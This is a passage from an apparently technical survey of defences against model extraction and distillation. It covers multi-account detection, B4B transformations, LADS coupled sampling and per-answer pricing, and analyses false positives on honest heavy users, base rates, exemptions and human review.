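This is accurate enough to guide an investigation but not to ban accounts automatically. At 95%, an average account from the group still ranks below 5% of the outsiders, or 150 out of 3,000. In a smaller test on Khilar's own server, the top-ranked accounts were all correct for one group but only 29% correct for another. The first group represented a legitimate company that spread its work over several accounts.

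Searching without any known accounts was much less successful. When the monitor searched all the accounts on the service, it found none of the simulated groups that took turns in a fixed order. It found 46 real accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to the same model. Such similar counts are very unlikely unless one program is sharing out the requests. A later search of the busiest accounts in another hour found a similar group of 56. The logs don't show who ran these accounts or why, and sharing accounts in this way may be legitimate on an open platform.

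The method relies on workers moving between accounts. If every worker keeps to its own account, the timestamps look like those of separate honest customers running automated jobs, and no timing test can distinguish them. An extractor with fewer workers than accounts has to move some of its workers. Suppose a query monitor's evidence against an account reaches ε√v after v queries, and the monitor raises an alarm at z. Each account can then send (z/ε)² queries, which plays the role of B. With ε = 0.1 and z = 3, that is 900 queries, so a campaign of a million needs 1,112 accounts. An extractor with 100 workers has to move a worker to a new account at least 1,012 times, and each move may leave a trace. An extractor with 1,112 workers running at once avoids these moves, and the proxy network with over 20,000 simultaneous accounts suggests that some extractors can manage this.

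Ordinary rate limits make evading detection slower. Khilar simulated an extractor that had 40 accounts and eight workers, knew every timing detector, and chose its dispatcher accordingly. When each account could send 15 requests a minute, the extractor could avoid detection with almost no loss of speed. When the limit was three a minute, the fastest method that escaped detection ran at 55–61% of the speed of rotating through the accounts. With 40 workers under the same limit, the figure was 83–87%.

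## Making answers hard to combine across accounts

A provider that can't tell which accounts belong together can still try to make extra accounts less useful. It can change the form of each account's answers so that a client can't simply pool them. It can also make the answers to similar queries repeat each other across accounts, or charge for each answer regardless of who asked.

### A different transformation for each account

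When a client opens an account with an encoder behind B4B, the system picks a random transformation and applies it to every embedding the account receives. Dubiński and colleagues propose five kinds, which a provider can combine:

- Affine: multiply the embedding by a matrix and add a constant vector.
- Pad: attach constant values to the embedding.
- Add: insert constant values at random positions.
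- Shuffle: put the numbers in a different order.
- Binary: convert the embedding into a string of zeros and ones.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, r. One account receives 2r + 1 and another receives 3 − r. An image with r = 4 gives 9 in the first account and −1 in the second, so a copy trained on both sets of answers would get contradictory targets.

Transforming the embeddings barely affects a client with one account. Most of the tests use a linear classifier, which scores an embedding r as w·r + c. If the client receives z = Ar + b instead, and A is invertible, the weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and the constant c − w′·b give exactly the same scores, so training can find an equally good classifier. Without added noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.4% for the original embeddings, 90.2% for affine ones and 88.8% for binary ones. Binary embeddings lowered accuracy more on house numbers, from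 70.7% to 59.5% with the DINO encoder. Xu and colleagues reused the affine and shuffle transformations for graph networks and lost less than 3% of accuracy.

Classifiers are a favourable test, though, because many clients use embeddings for search and compare them by distance or angle. Shuffling preserves both, but a general affine transformation doesn't, so it may change an image's nearest neighbour.

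Transformations also work only on answers that are vectors, because a provider can't shuffle the label "cat" or a paragraph of text without making it useless to the reader.

### What extra accounts gained

To pool embeddings from two accounts, a client has to convert one account's answers into the other's form. In the experiments, each account therefore used its first 10,000 queries on shared images, and the extractor learned the conversion from these. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers built on the copies.

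| Accounts | Queries per account | Defence | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | None | 65.2% | 64.9% | 63.1% |
| 1 | 50,000 | B4B | 35.7% | 31.5% | 19.7% |
| 1 | 100,000 | B4B | 12.0% | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 50,000 | B4B | 39.6% | 38.5% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 33,300 | B4B | 33.9% | 38.6% | 21.2% |
| 4 | 25,000 | B4B | 34.0% | 34.5% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 20,000 | B4B | 32.7% | 32.5% | 29.6% |
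| 6 | 16,700 | B4B | 26.6% | 26.9% | 24.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues conclude that B4B prevents multi-account extraction, and every copy was far worse than one made without the defence. But splitting queries across accounts still helped the attacker. With 100,000 queries, a copy made with two accounts scored 39.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.0% for one account.

The advantage shrank with more accounts partly because the total stayed at about 100,000 queries. Each additional account used another 10,000 of those queries on the shared images, so ten accounts would have left none for anything else. A real extractor would probably open more accounts to send more queries, but the experiments didn't include such a case, for example six accounts with 50,000 queries each.

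### Noise and transformations

Transforming a single account's answers doesn't hinder extraction, because a copy of the transformed encoder is about as useful as a copy of the original. The fall from 65.2% to 35.7% with one account must therefore come from B4B's noise, which grows with coverage. The two accounts that made 50,000 queries each presumably received similar noise, and the copy made from their combined answers was only slightly better. So noise probably explains most of the gap between 39.6% and the undefended result, though the transformations may have kept the second account from adding more.

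Results at other settings support this. When Dubiński and colleagues made the noise rise at 30% coverage instead of 80%, the accuracy of the two-account copy fell from 39.6% to 29.2%, and accuracy for honest users on CIFAR-10 fell to 88.1%. With six accounts, each account covers less of the space and receives less noise, so the shared images and conversion errors probably matter more. The exact split between these and the noise is unknown because the researchers did not test several accounts with noise but without transformations.

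Simple algebra suggests that affine transformations are weak protection on their own. The conversion between two affine forms is itself affine. If embeddings have d numbers, each number in the converted embedding depends on d weights and a constant, so d + 1 exact answers about shared images determine the conversion, provided that none is redundant. Logistic regression requires the same number. SimSiam's embeddings have 2,048 numbers, so 2,049 images would be enough, about a fifth of what the experiments used.

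If K accounts send B queries each and share m images, the client gets answers about

B + (K − 1) × (B − m)

different images. For six accounts with 16,700 queries, that is about 50,000 images when m is 10,000 and about 90,000 when m is 2,049. Without noise, an affine transformation is therefore a fixed fee for each extra account, equal to 4% of an account with 50,000 queries.

Noise increases the number of queries a client must repeat across accounts, because errors in the shared answers carry over to every converted embedding. But B4B adds the least noise to an account's first answers. An account's first 2,049 queries can fill at most half the buckets, and with half filled, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.006. This doesn't show that the conversion would be accurate, because small errors can grow when a client solves for so many unknowns.

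The count doesn't apply to binary embeddings. In a test without noise, they were the hardest to convert, even with 10,000 shared images. However, the test used only a linear conversion, and binary embeddings also reduce accuracy the most for honest clients.

Later attacks did better than the ones in the table. *BESA* (2025) tries to recover the original embeddings from altered ones. *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that gets past B4B's coverage estimate, noise and transformations, and produces a copy that performs almost as well as the original. The table therefore shows how B4B performed against one extraction method in 2023, and its results aren't an upper limit on how well an attack can do. Libon and colleagues describe a similar history in other areas of machine learning security, where defences that worked against fixed attacks later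 failed against attackers who adapted.

### Coupling the randomness of answers

Lossless anti-distillation sampling (LADS), a method by Diao and colleagues, is meant for models that generate text or images. It leaves each account's answers statistically unchanged but makes the answers of different accounts depend on each other. Khilar lists it among the defences that do not rely on detection.

A generative model's answer x depends on the query q and random noise ε, written x = G(q, ε). A language model can choose each word by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. Suppose "cat" has a score of 1.0 and "dog" 0.5, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 1.1. The totals are 1.2 and 1.6, so the model picks "dog". If another account sends the same prompt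 and gets the same random numbers, it receives the same word.

LADS decides which queries share their noise in four steps:

1. It sorts the query into one of p buckets by meaning.
2. It adds one to the account's count for that bucket.
3. It calculates a seed from the bucket and the count.
4. It generates the noise from the seed with a secret key, and then the answer.

Every account's fifth question about fractions thus gets the same noise. If two such questions are identical, their answers are too, and if they are only similar, their answers will often be similar, so the client learns less from the second one.

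Within one account, no combination of bucket and count occurs twice, so each query gets new noise. As long as the pseudorandom numbers are indistinguishable from random ones, the account's answers have the same probabilities as without the defence and are just as independent. An honest client with one account therefore loses nothing, whereas B4B's noise makes answers worse. Opening a new account doesn't give an extractor a fresh start, because the counts begin at one again and the account receives noise that earlier accounts have already had.

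The number of different noise draws that K accounts receive is

Σ max(a₁ᵢ, …, a_Kᵢ), over all buckets i,

where a_kᵢ is the number of queries account k has sent in bucket i. If 50 accounts each send 20,000 queries with the same mix of topics, they get a million answers but only 20,000 different noise draws, as many as one account would get.

The developers also derive an upper limit on how much worse a student model does on new data than on its training data. For K accounts with T queries each, the main term shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT) with ordinary sampling and 1/√(NT) with LADS, where N is the number of buckets the task uses. A looser upper limit doesn't prove that the student does worse. The limit also predicts a difference only if N is much smaller than K, which wasn't the case in their experiments. The evidence for LADS is therefore mainly experimental.

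### Tests on images and text

In the image experiment, 50 simulated accounts sent a million requests to an image generator, and the developers trained a smaller model on the results. They varied how much of the noise the accounts shared and how often the system put a request in the right bucket. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images more closely resemble real ones.

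| Shared noise and correct buckets | Student's FID, large original | Student's FID, small original |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary sampling) | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| 70% | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 90% | 21.1 | 22.7 |
| 100% | 29.8 | 25.9 |

The defence worked well at 90% but had almost no effect at 70%. Since the two settings changed together, the table doesn't show which mattered more.

For text, the developers took questions from public training sets and had a large Qwen model write nine rephrasings of each. The model answered all ten versions as if each came from a different account. Versions in the same bucket shared a seed 70% of the time. The experiment used two maths tests, GSM8K and MATH, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

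| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

(The text that accompanies these results gives smaller gains under LADS on GSM8K, which don't match the accuracies.)

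The students kept between 56% and 81% of what they would have gained, so LADS made distillation less efficient but far from useless. The experiment did not include a student trained on only one version of each question, which is roughly what a single account could collect, so we can't tell how much the other nine accounts still contributed. Ten rephrasings of one question are also an easy case for LADS, because the answers overlap so much. An extractor with 75,000 different questions would probably lose less.

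### Accounts that ask about different things

LADS assumes that an extractor's accounts ask about the same topics. Suppose two accounts each send 50 algebra and 50 geometry questions. Their 200 answers use only 100 different noise draws. If one account instead sent all 100 algebra questions and the other sent all 100 geometry questions, the answers would use 200 different draws and have no coupling. The developers acknowledge this weakness but argue that the buckets are secret and hard to reconstruct. They tested errors in sorting questions into buckets, but did not test an extractor who tries to avoid the coupling.

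A meter with separate totals for each topic might notice such specialised accounts, but nobody appears to have tested it together with LADS.

Some honest clients also use several accounts. The developers give the example of a large academic evaluation that sends equivalent prompts from many accounts, where the coupling would make the answers less varied. They recommend that providers offer such clients approved access without the coupling.

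LADS can only couple answers that contain randomness, so it has no effect on a classifier or encoder that always gives the same answer to the same input.

### A price that ignores the account

Dziedzic and colleagues point out that a client with several accounts still has to solve their proof-of-work puzzles in each one. But the puzzles' difficulty depends on the account's history, so a new account starts with easy ones. They suggest instead basing the difficulty for each answer only on that answer's leakage score, but they left designing and testing this idea to future work.

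Suppose the provider charges each account the square of its total leakage. A client who collects 100 units through one account pays 10,000, but a client who splits them evenly across ten accounts pays only 10 × 100 = 1,000. If every unit has the same price, the client pays the same amount however many accounts it uses, and the provider doesn't need to store a total or identify anyone.

In exchange, the provider gives up charging more as a client accumulates answers, so extraction with ordinary queries costs the same as ordinary use. The MixMatch extractor would even pay less in total than the standard client.

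The price could rise steeply with the score, as Dziedzic and colleagues propose, but honest clients would then pay more for ambiguous images too. Suppose the provider of the MNIST classifier wants an answer with Knockoff's average score, 0.53, to cost 100 times as much as one with the standard client's average, 0.26. If the price grows exponentially with the score, an honest client's most ambiguous image, with a score near the maximum of 0.69, would cost about 1,500 times as much as one scoring 0.26.

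*FlowGuard* (2026), which protects models that detect intrusions into energy systems, also judges each query only by its content. It estimates how probable the query would be in normal traffic and compares that estimate with a threshold, so the verdict is the same whether the queries come from one account or thousands. However, it was evaluated only against attacks that generate artificial queries.

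Pricing by score suits classifiers best, since text still lacks a reliable score.

A detector with a short memory is a compromise between judging single queries and keeping a lifetime total. Mei and colleagues' detector examines windows of at most 64 queries, so they argue that an extractor would need thousands of accounts to escape it. At fewer than 64 queries per account, 100,000 queries would take about 1,600 accounts. Several of the campaigns alleged by Anthropic used at least that many. A shorter window would increase the number of accounts needed but make the detector less accurate.

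## False positives on honest heavy users

A less accurate detector also penalises honest clients more often. Heavy users are most at risk because their metered totals are large, and they are often a provider's most valuable customers.

### Which honest clients look like extractors

Different methods tend to flag different kinds of honest client:

| Honest client | What the provider sees | Methods most likely to flag it |
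|---|---|---|
| Company with many products | Unrelated tasks in one account | Coverage |
| Reseller | Many people's requests in one account | Coverage, total scores |
| Evaluation team | Thousands of exam-style questions, often from several accounts | Window tests, population monitors |
| Researcher | Systematic or slightly altered inputs | Per-answer scores, checks for similar queries |
| Client with unusual data | Inputs unlike the training data or normal traffic | Per-answer scores, window tests |

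B4B assumes that one task fills only a small region of the embedding space. Dubiński and colleagues support this with a plot in which the embeddings from different tasks form separate clusters. But if tasks occupy separate regions, each new task fills many new buckets. If each of a company's products fills 30% of the buckets and the overlaps are random, two products fill 51%, three 66% and four 76%. At 76%, B4B's noise reaches the level that made classifiers useless in the experiments. If the products overlap less than they would at random, the company reaches that level sooner.

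A reseller's account accumulates the leakage to all its customers, even if none of them has learned much. An honest reseller's queries may look just like those of the relay that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot. The difference is whether the company saves the answers for training, which the provider can't see.

Per-answer scores can penalise a client for small differences. In the proof-of-work experiments of Dziedzic and colleagues, one simulated extractor sent slightly altered photographs to the house-number classifier. Its total score was 8,763, 11% higher than the standard client's 7,918, but the puzzles increased the time its queries took from 859 seconds to 6,424. A researcher testing how well the classifier copes with small changes to its inputs might send similar photographs, as might a company whose cameras differ from those that produced the training data.

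For language models, Lee's simulation includes both distillers and honest power users:

| | Distiller | Honest power user |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 4 | 5 |
| Requests per session | 33 | 25 |
| Tokens per session | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Average time between requests | 3 s | 12 s |
| Share of use through the API | 95% | 25% |
| New topic coverage per session | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The distiller and the honest user send about the same number of requests a day, and the honest user consumes twice as many tokens. The distiller stands out by using the API, sending requests at regular intervals and filling in templates, but a company's software does the same when it sorts support tickets or summarises documents. Lee chose the numbers by hand, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

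### How the experiments represented honest clients

The original experiments hardly tested honest heavy users. The proof-of-work server predicted a normal metered total from clients who sent random in-distribution images, so the standard client, who did the same, was bound to stay close to it. Dziedzic and colleagues still allowed the puzzles to double even this client's total time, an increase they call "non-negligible".

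In the B4B experiments, each honest client had a single task with ten classes. Dubiński and colleagues set the heavy penalty at 80% coverage to leave room for harder tasks. They acknowledge that lowering the threshold to 50% might harm clients whose tasks are more complex than CIFAR-10. Even a company with two unrelated products could exceed 50%.

The later window test for language models has a similar gap. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* measured false positives by randomly splitting each set of normal queries, using 80% as the reference and 20% as the honest test traffic. The reported rate of 0.3% therefore reflects chance differences between samples from one source. It doesn't show how often the detector would flag an honest client whose queries differ from the rest.

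When the researchers ran the older detector PRADA on text in its original form, it flagged 51.6% of honest clients and 49.0% of extractors, so it was slightly more likely to flag an honest client than an extractor.

### When extractors are rare

Even a low false positive rate produces many false positives if almost all accounts are honest. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to extractors, and its meter catches 90% of extractors with a false positive rate of 1%. The meter flags 90 extractor accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts belongs to an extractor. For half of the flagged accounts to belong to extractors, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one honest account in 11,000.

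The result changes if extractors are more common. If 24,000 of the million accounts were extractors, the total Anthropic reported for three laboratories, the same meter would flag 21,600 of them and 9,760 honest accounts. More than two thirds of the flagged accounts would then be extractors. The provider doesn't know in advance how common extractors are.

Lee's simulation shows the same effect. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 99% of malicious sessions, and 77% of the sessions it flagged were malicious. But malicious sessions made up 3.2% of the total. If they had made up 0.01%, only about 1% of the flagged sessions would have been malicious.

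A low average false positive rate can also hide a high rate among heavy users. Suppose 10,000 of the million accounts belong to honest heavy users. A meter that flags all of them and no light users has an average false positive rate of only 1%. A provider therefore needs to measure the rate separately for heavy users, and ideally for each type of client in the first table.

If a meter checks every account weekly with a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 41% of honest accounts at least once a year. In practice, errors probably fall repeatedly on the same accounts, which affects fewer clients but makes the service much worse for them.

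### False alarms on real traffic

The best evidence on false alarms comes from Khilar's tests on chat logs, which also included honest groups that ran the maths benchmark GSM8K from 3 or 10 accounts. In the development weeks, these groups set off the size-based monitor 79–80% of the time, about as often as distillation did. On the 17 later weeks, the results were:

| Monitor | Distillation (maths problems) | Benchmark, 10 accounts | Benchmark, 3 accounts |
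|---|---|---|---|
| Size-based | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Hollowed | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Hollowed, up to 20 groups | 97% | 97% | 93% |

Hollowed selection flagged every group of ten but often missed groups of three, probably because it looks for many accounts that deviate in the same direction. Groups that ran MMLU, a benchmark with questions on many subjects, set off the size-based monitor in only 2–7% of the development weeks. The monitor evidently responds when several accounts concentrate on an unusual topic, whatever their purpose.

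Benchmark questions can stand out more than a distiller's. The size-based monitor caught 94% of simulated extraction campaigns that sent GSM8K's human-written questions, compared with 79% of those that sent generated maths problems.

Khilar also ran the window test on each week's whole population. It raised false alarms in 11.6% of cases, although its threshold was meant to allow 1%. Each alarm concerns the whole week's traffic, so 11.6% is not the share of accounts flagged. The likely reason for the difference from 0.3% is that real traffic and the number of accounts change from week to week. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* also warns that a reference can become outdated as honest traffic drifts.

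When Khilar set the threshold afterwards to make the actual false-alarm rate 1%, the window test still caught 58% of the maths campaigns. The test could therefore distinguish many campaigns from honest traffic, but a provider would have to set the threshold before seeing the coming weeks' traffic.

Honest accounts also resemble each other more at some times than at others. Khilar measured how coordinated they were, relative to the same queries shuffled among accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean no more coordination than chance, and the measured ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. A provider that sets its threshold when few honest groups are active may get many false alarms when more become active.

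In Khilar's controlled test with images, honest groups of ten accounts with a shared narrow interest had concentration scores (S) between 83 and 159, while the attacks scored 26 to 30. One such group per period was enough to hide the attacks from monitors that used only concentration, because a threshold low enough to catch the attacks also flags the honest group.

Khilar estimates that for a service with 100,000 accounts, the monitor examining up to 20 groups would flag about 160 honest accounts a week. That is only 0.16% of accounts, but it adds up to over 8,000 flags a year.

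### Why a better detector may not help

Some false positives come from a poor detector, but others are unavoidable because an honest group and a campaign send the same kinds of queries. Khilar derived an upper limit of α/π, where α is the tolerated false alarm rate and π is the share of weeks with such an honest group. This limit follows from a short argument.

Suppose an honest evaluation team is active in half of all weeks without a campaign, and its queries have exactly the same statistical pattern as the extractor's. The provider tolerates false alarms in 2% of weeks without a campaign. Over 1,000 such weeks, the team is active in 500, and the monitor may raise at most 20 alarms. Even if all 20 fall in the team's active weeks, the monitor flags at most 20/500 = 4% of those weeks. Because the monitor can't distinguish the extractor's queries from the team's, it also catches the extractor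 at most 4% of the time.

The argument assumes that the whole pattern matches, including how the accounts relate to each other, and that the team's activity is independent of what everyone else does that week. If the patterns differ slightly, the monitor can exceed the formula's limit by at most that difference. If matching honest groups are rarer than the tolerated false alarms, the formula gives a value above 100%, so it sets no limit.

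Khilar's benchmark teams don't prove that the limit applies to real distillers. Hollowed selection distinguished teams of three accounts from campaigns of 50 fairly well, so the two had clearly different patterns. Resellers and relays are more likely to match the campaigns' patterns.

Cryptography suggests another limit, which can apply even if the queries differ. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, showed how a client can learn certain functions through queries that reveal nothing useful to an observer with limited computing power. The client disguises its informative queries as random ones and keeps a secret that lets it interpret the answers. Karchmer later applied the idea to model extraction and showed that, for decision trees of moderate size, a monitor cannot stop every efficient extractor if it only observes queries, runs efficiently and lets through honest clients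 who send random inputs.

The proof assumes that a standard problem called learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, someone sees many random strings of bits and is told, sometimes wrongly, whether a secret selection of each string's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They have to find the secret selection. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to photographs or text, because honest clients don't send random bits in those settings. A strict limit on the total number of answers could still stop the extractor, but it would also stop an honest client who sent as many random inputs.

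### Judging a detector by unreliable labels

To reduce false positives, a provider first has to know which of its alarms were false. Lee's detector was scored on how many malicious sessions it found and how many of its alarms were correct. It scored much worse against a safety team's labels than against the true labels, and labels from investigations gave a score in between.

| Labels | Score |
|---|---|
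| The truth, known only in the simulation | 0.993 |
| Results of investigations, which arrive late | 0.609 |
| Labels a safety team would normally have | 0.313 |

The detector covers eight kinds of misuse, so these scores aren't for distillation alone. The everyday labels come mostly from account suspensions, some of them mistaken. Under these labels, if the detector correctly clears an honest client the provider once suspended, that counts as a missed attacker. If it flags a distiller nobody had noticed, that counts as a false positive.

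Labels for distillation are especially scarce in the simulation. Only 10% of distillation sessions are ever labeled, after a median delay of 90 days. Lee assumed these figures because distillers resemble honest users, such as people teaching themselves a subject.

Lee trained the detector on the everyday labels, and it still scored almost perfectly against the true labels. Real labels might hurt its accuracy more, because Lee mislabeled accounts at random, whereas a real provider's mistaken suspensions may mostly affect heavy users. A detector trained on those suspensions would learn to flag heavy users too.

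### Milder penalties and slower decisions

A provider can make false positives less harmful, without making them rarer, by using milder penalties. A short delay for 10,000 honest accounts is much less serious than a ban. But milder penalties also hinder extractors less, and each type has its own drawbacks. Computing puzzles delay clients with slow hardware the most. If the provider adds noise to its answers, a company may build a product on bad ones. If the provider raises prices, an honest client with valuable work can pay them, but so can a well-funded extractor.

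The provider can also wait for more evidence before acting. When Khilar's monitors acted on the first weekly alarm, they raised a false alarm in about a quarter of simulated 16-week periods without a campaign. A different rule accumulates evidence over the weeks and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. Under this rule, the size-based monitor typically caught an undiluted campaign after three weeks instead of one. By then, the campaign had enough answers to raise the small student's maths score by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 8.8 after one week.

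Experiments on suspected accounts can also provide evidence, but they affect innocent clients. Khilar estimates that the slowdown test described earlier would affect about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign detected.

### Verified identity and exemptions

A university or a reseller can explain its traffic once the provider has verified its identity, and the provider can hold it to a contract. Identity checks cost money and exclude people who lack suitable documents or need to remain anonymous. They also don't show what a client does with the answers, since a verified company can still use them to train a rival model.

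Under an agreed exemption, an evaluation team tells the provider which accounts it will use and receives a higher budget. Removing those accounts from the monitored traffic can improve detection among the remaining accounts, because it leaves fewer unexplained honest groups. In the example above, reducing the share of weeks with such a group from 50% to 5% would raise the upper limit on detection from 4% to 40%.

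Extractors may apply for exemptions themselves or pay an approved client for access, so the provider still needs some limit on exempt accounts. Exemptions also create a problem for independent evaluators, because a provider that knows which accounts belong to an evaluator could give those accounts better answers than ordinary customers receive.

Separate baselines for different types of client are less generous than full exemptions. The provider compares each client with others of its type, such as resellers or software companies, so a high total is suspicious only if it is high for that type. This requires enough honest clients of each type to set a reliable threshold. It also gives extractors a reason to register as whichever type has the highest limit.

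Khilar calculated how many extractor accounts can hide among honest users of one type. If A accounts include a share q of that type, and an ideal monitor with a false alarm rate of α watches for w weeks, the number is roughly

√(2Aq × ln(1/α) / (w(1 − q))).

In the chat logs, only 0.25% of accounts mainly asked about maths. Among 100,000 accounts, an extractor could therefore hide about 14 maths accounts for twelve weeks at a false alarm rate of 1%. If 25% of accounts mainly asked about maths, as they might on a tutoring service, the extractor could hide about 160. The calculation assumes that each extractor account behaves exactly like an honest account of its type, so the provider can only notice that there are too many accounts of that type.

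### Human review and appeals

Khilar recommends using alarms to select accounts for human review instead of acting on them automatically. Reviewers can look at payments, contracts and the client's own explanation, which a query monitor doesn't measure. But if each review takes 15 minutes, checking the 10,000 honest accounts in the base-rate example would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The provider could start with the largest accounts, but it might miss an extractor who spreads queries thinly.

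Review also means employees may read confidential queries. It may not establish whether the user is honest, because a reviewer who sees only the queries is no better able than the monitor to tell a benchmark from distillation.

An appeal lets an honest client correct a mistake that the provider didn't notice. It works only if the client knows about the penalty, so a provider that adds noise to its responses should at least tell the client that it has restricted the account. The more precisely the provider explains the reason, the more it reveals about its meter. Extractors can appeal too. The provider can use successful appeals to correct its labels, but it shouldn't treat the lack of an appeal as evidence of extraction, because an honest client may move to a competitor instead.
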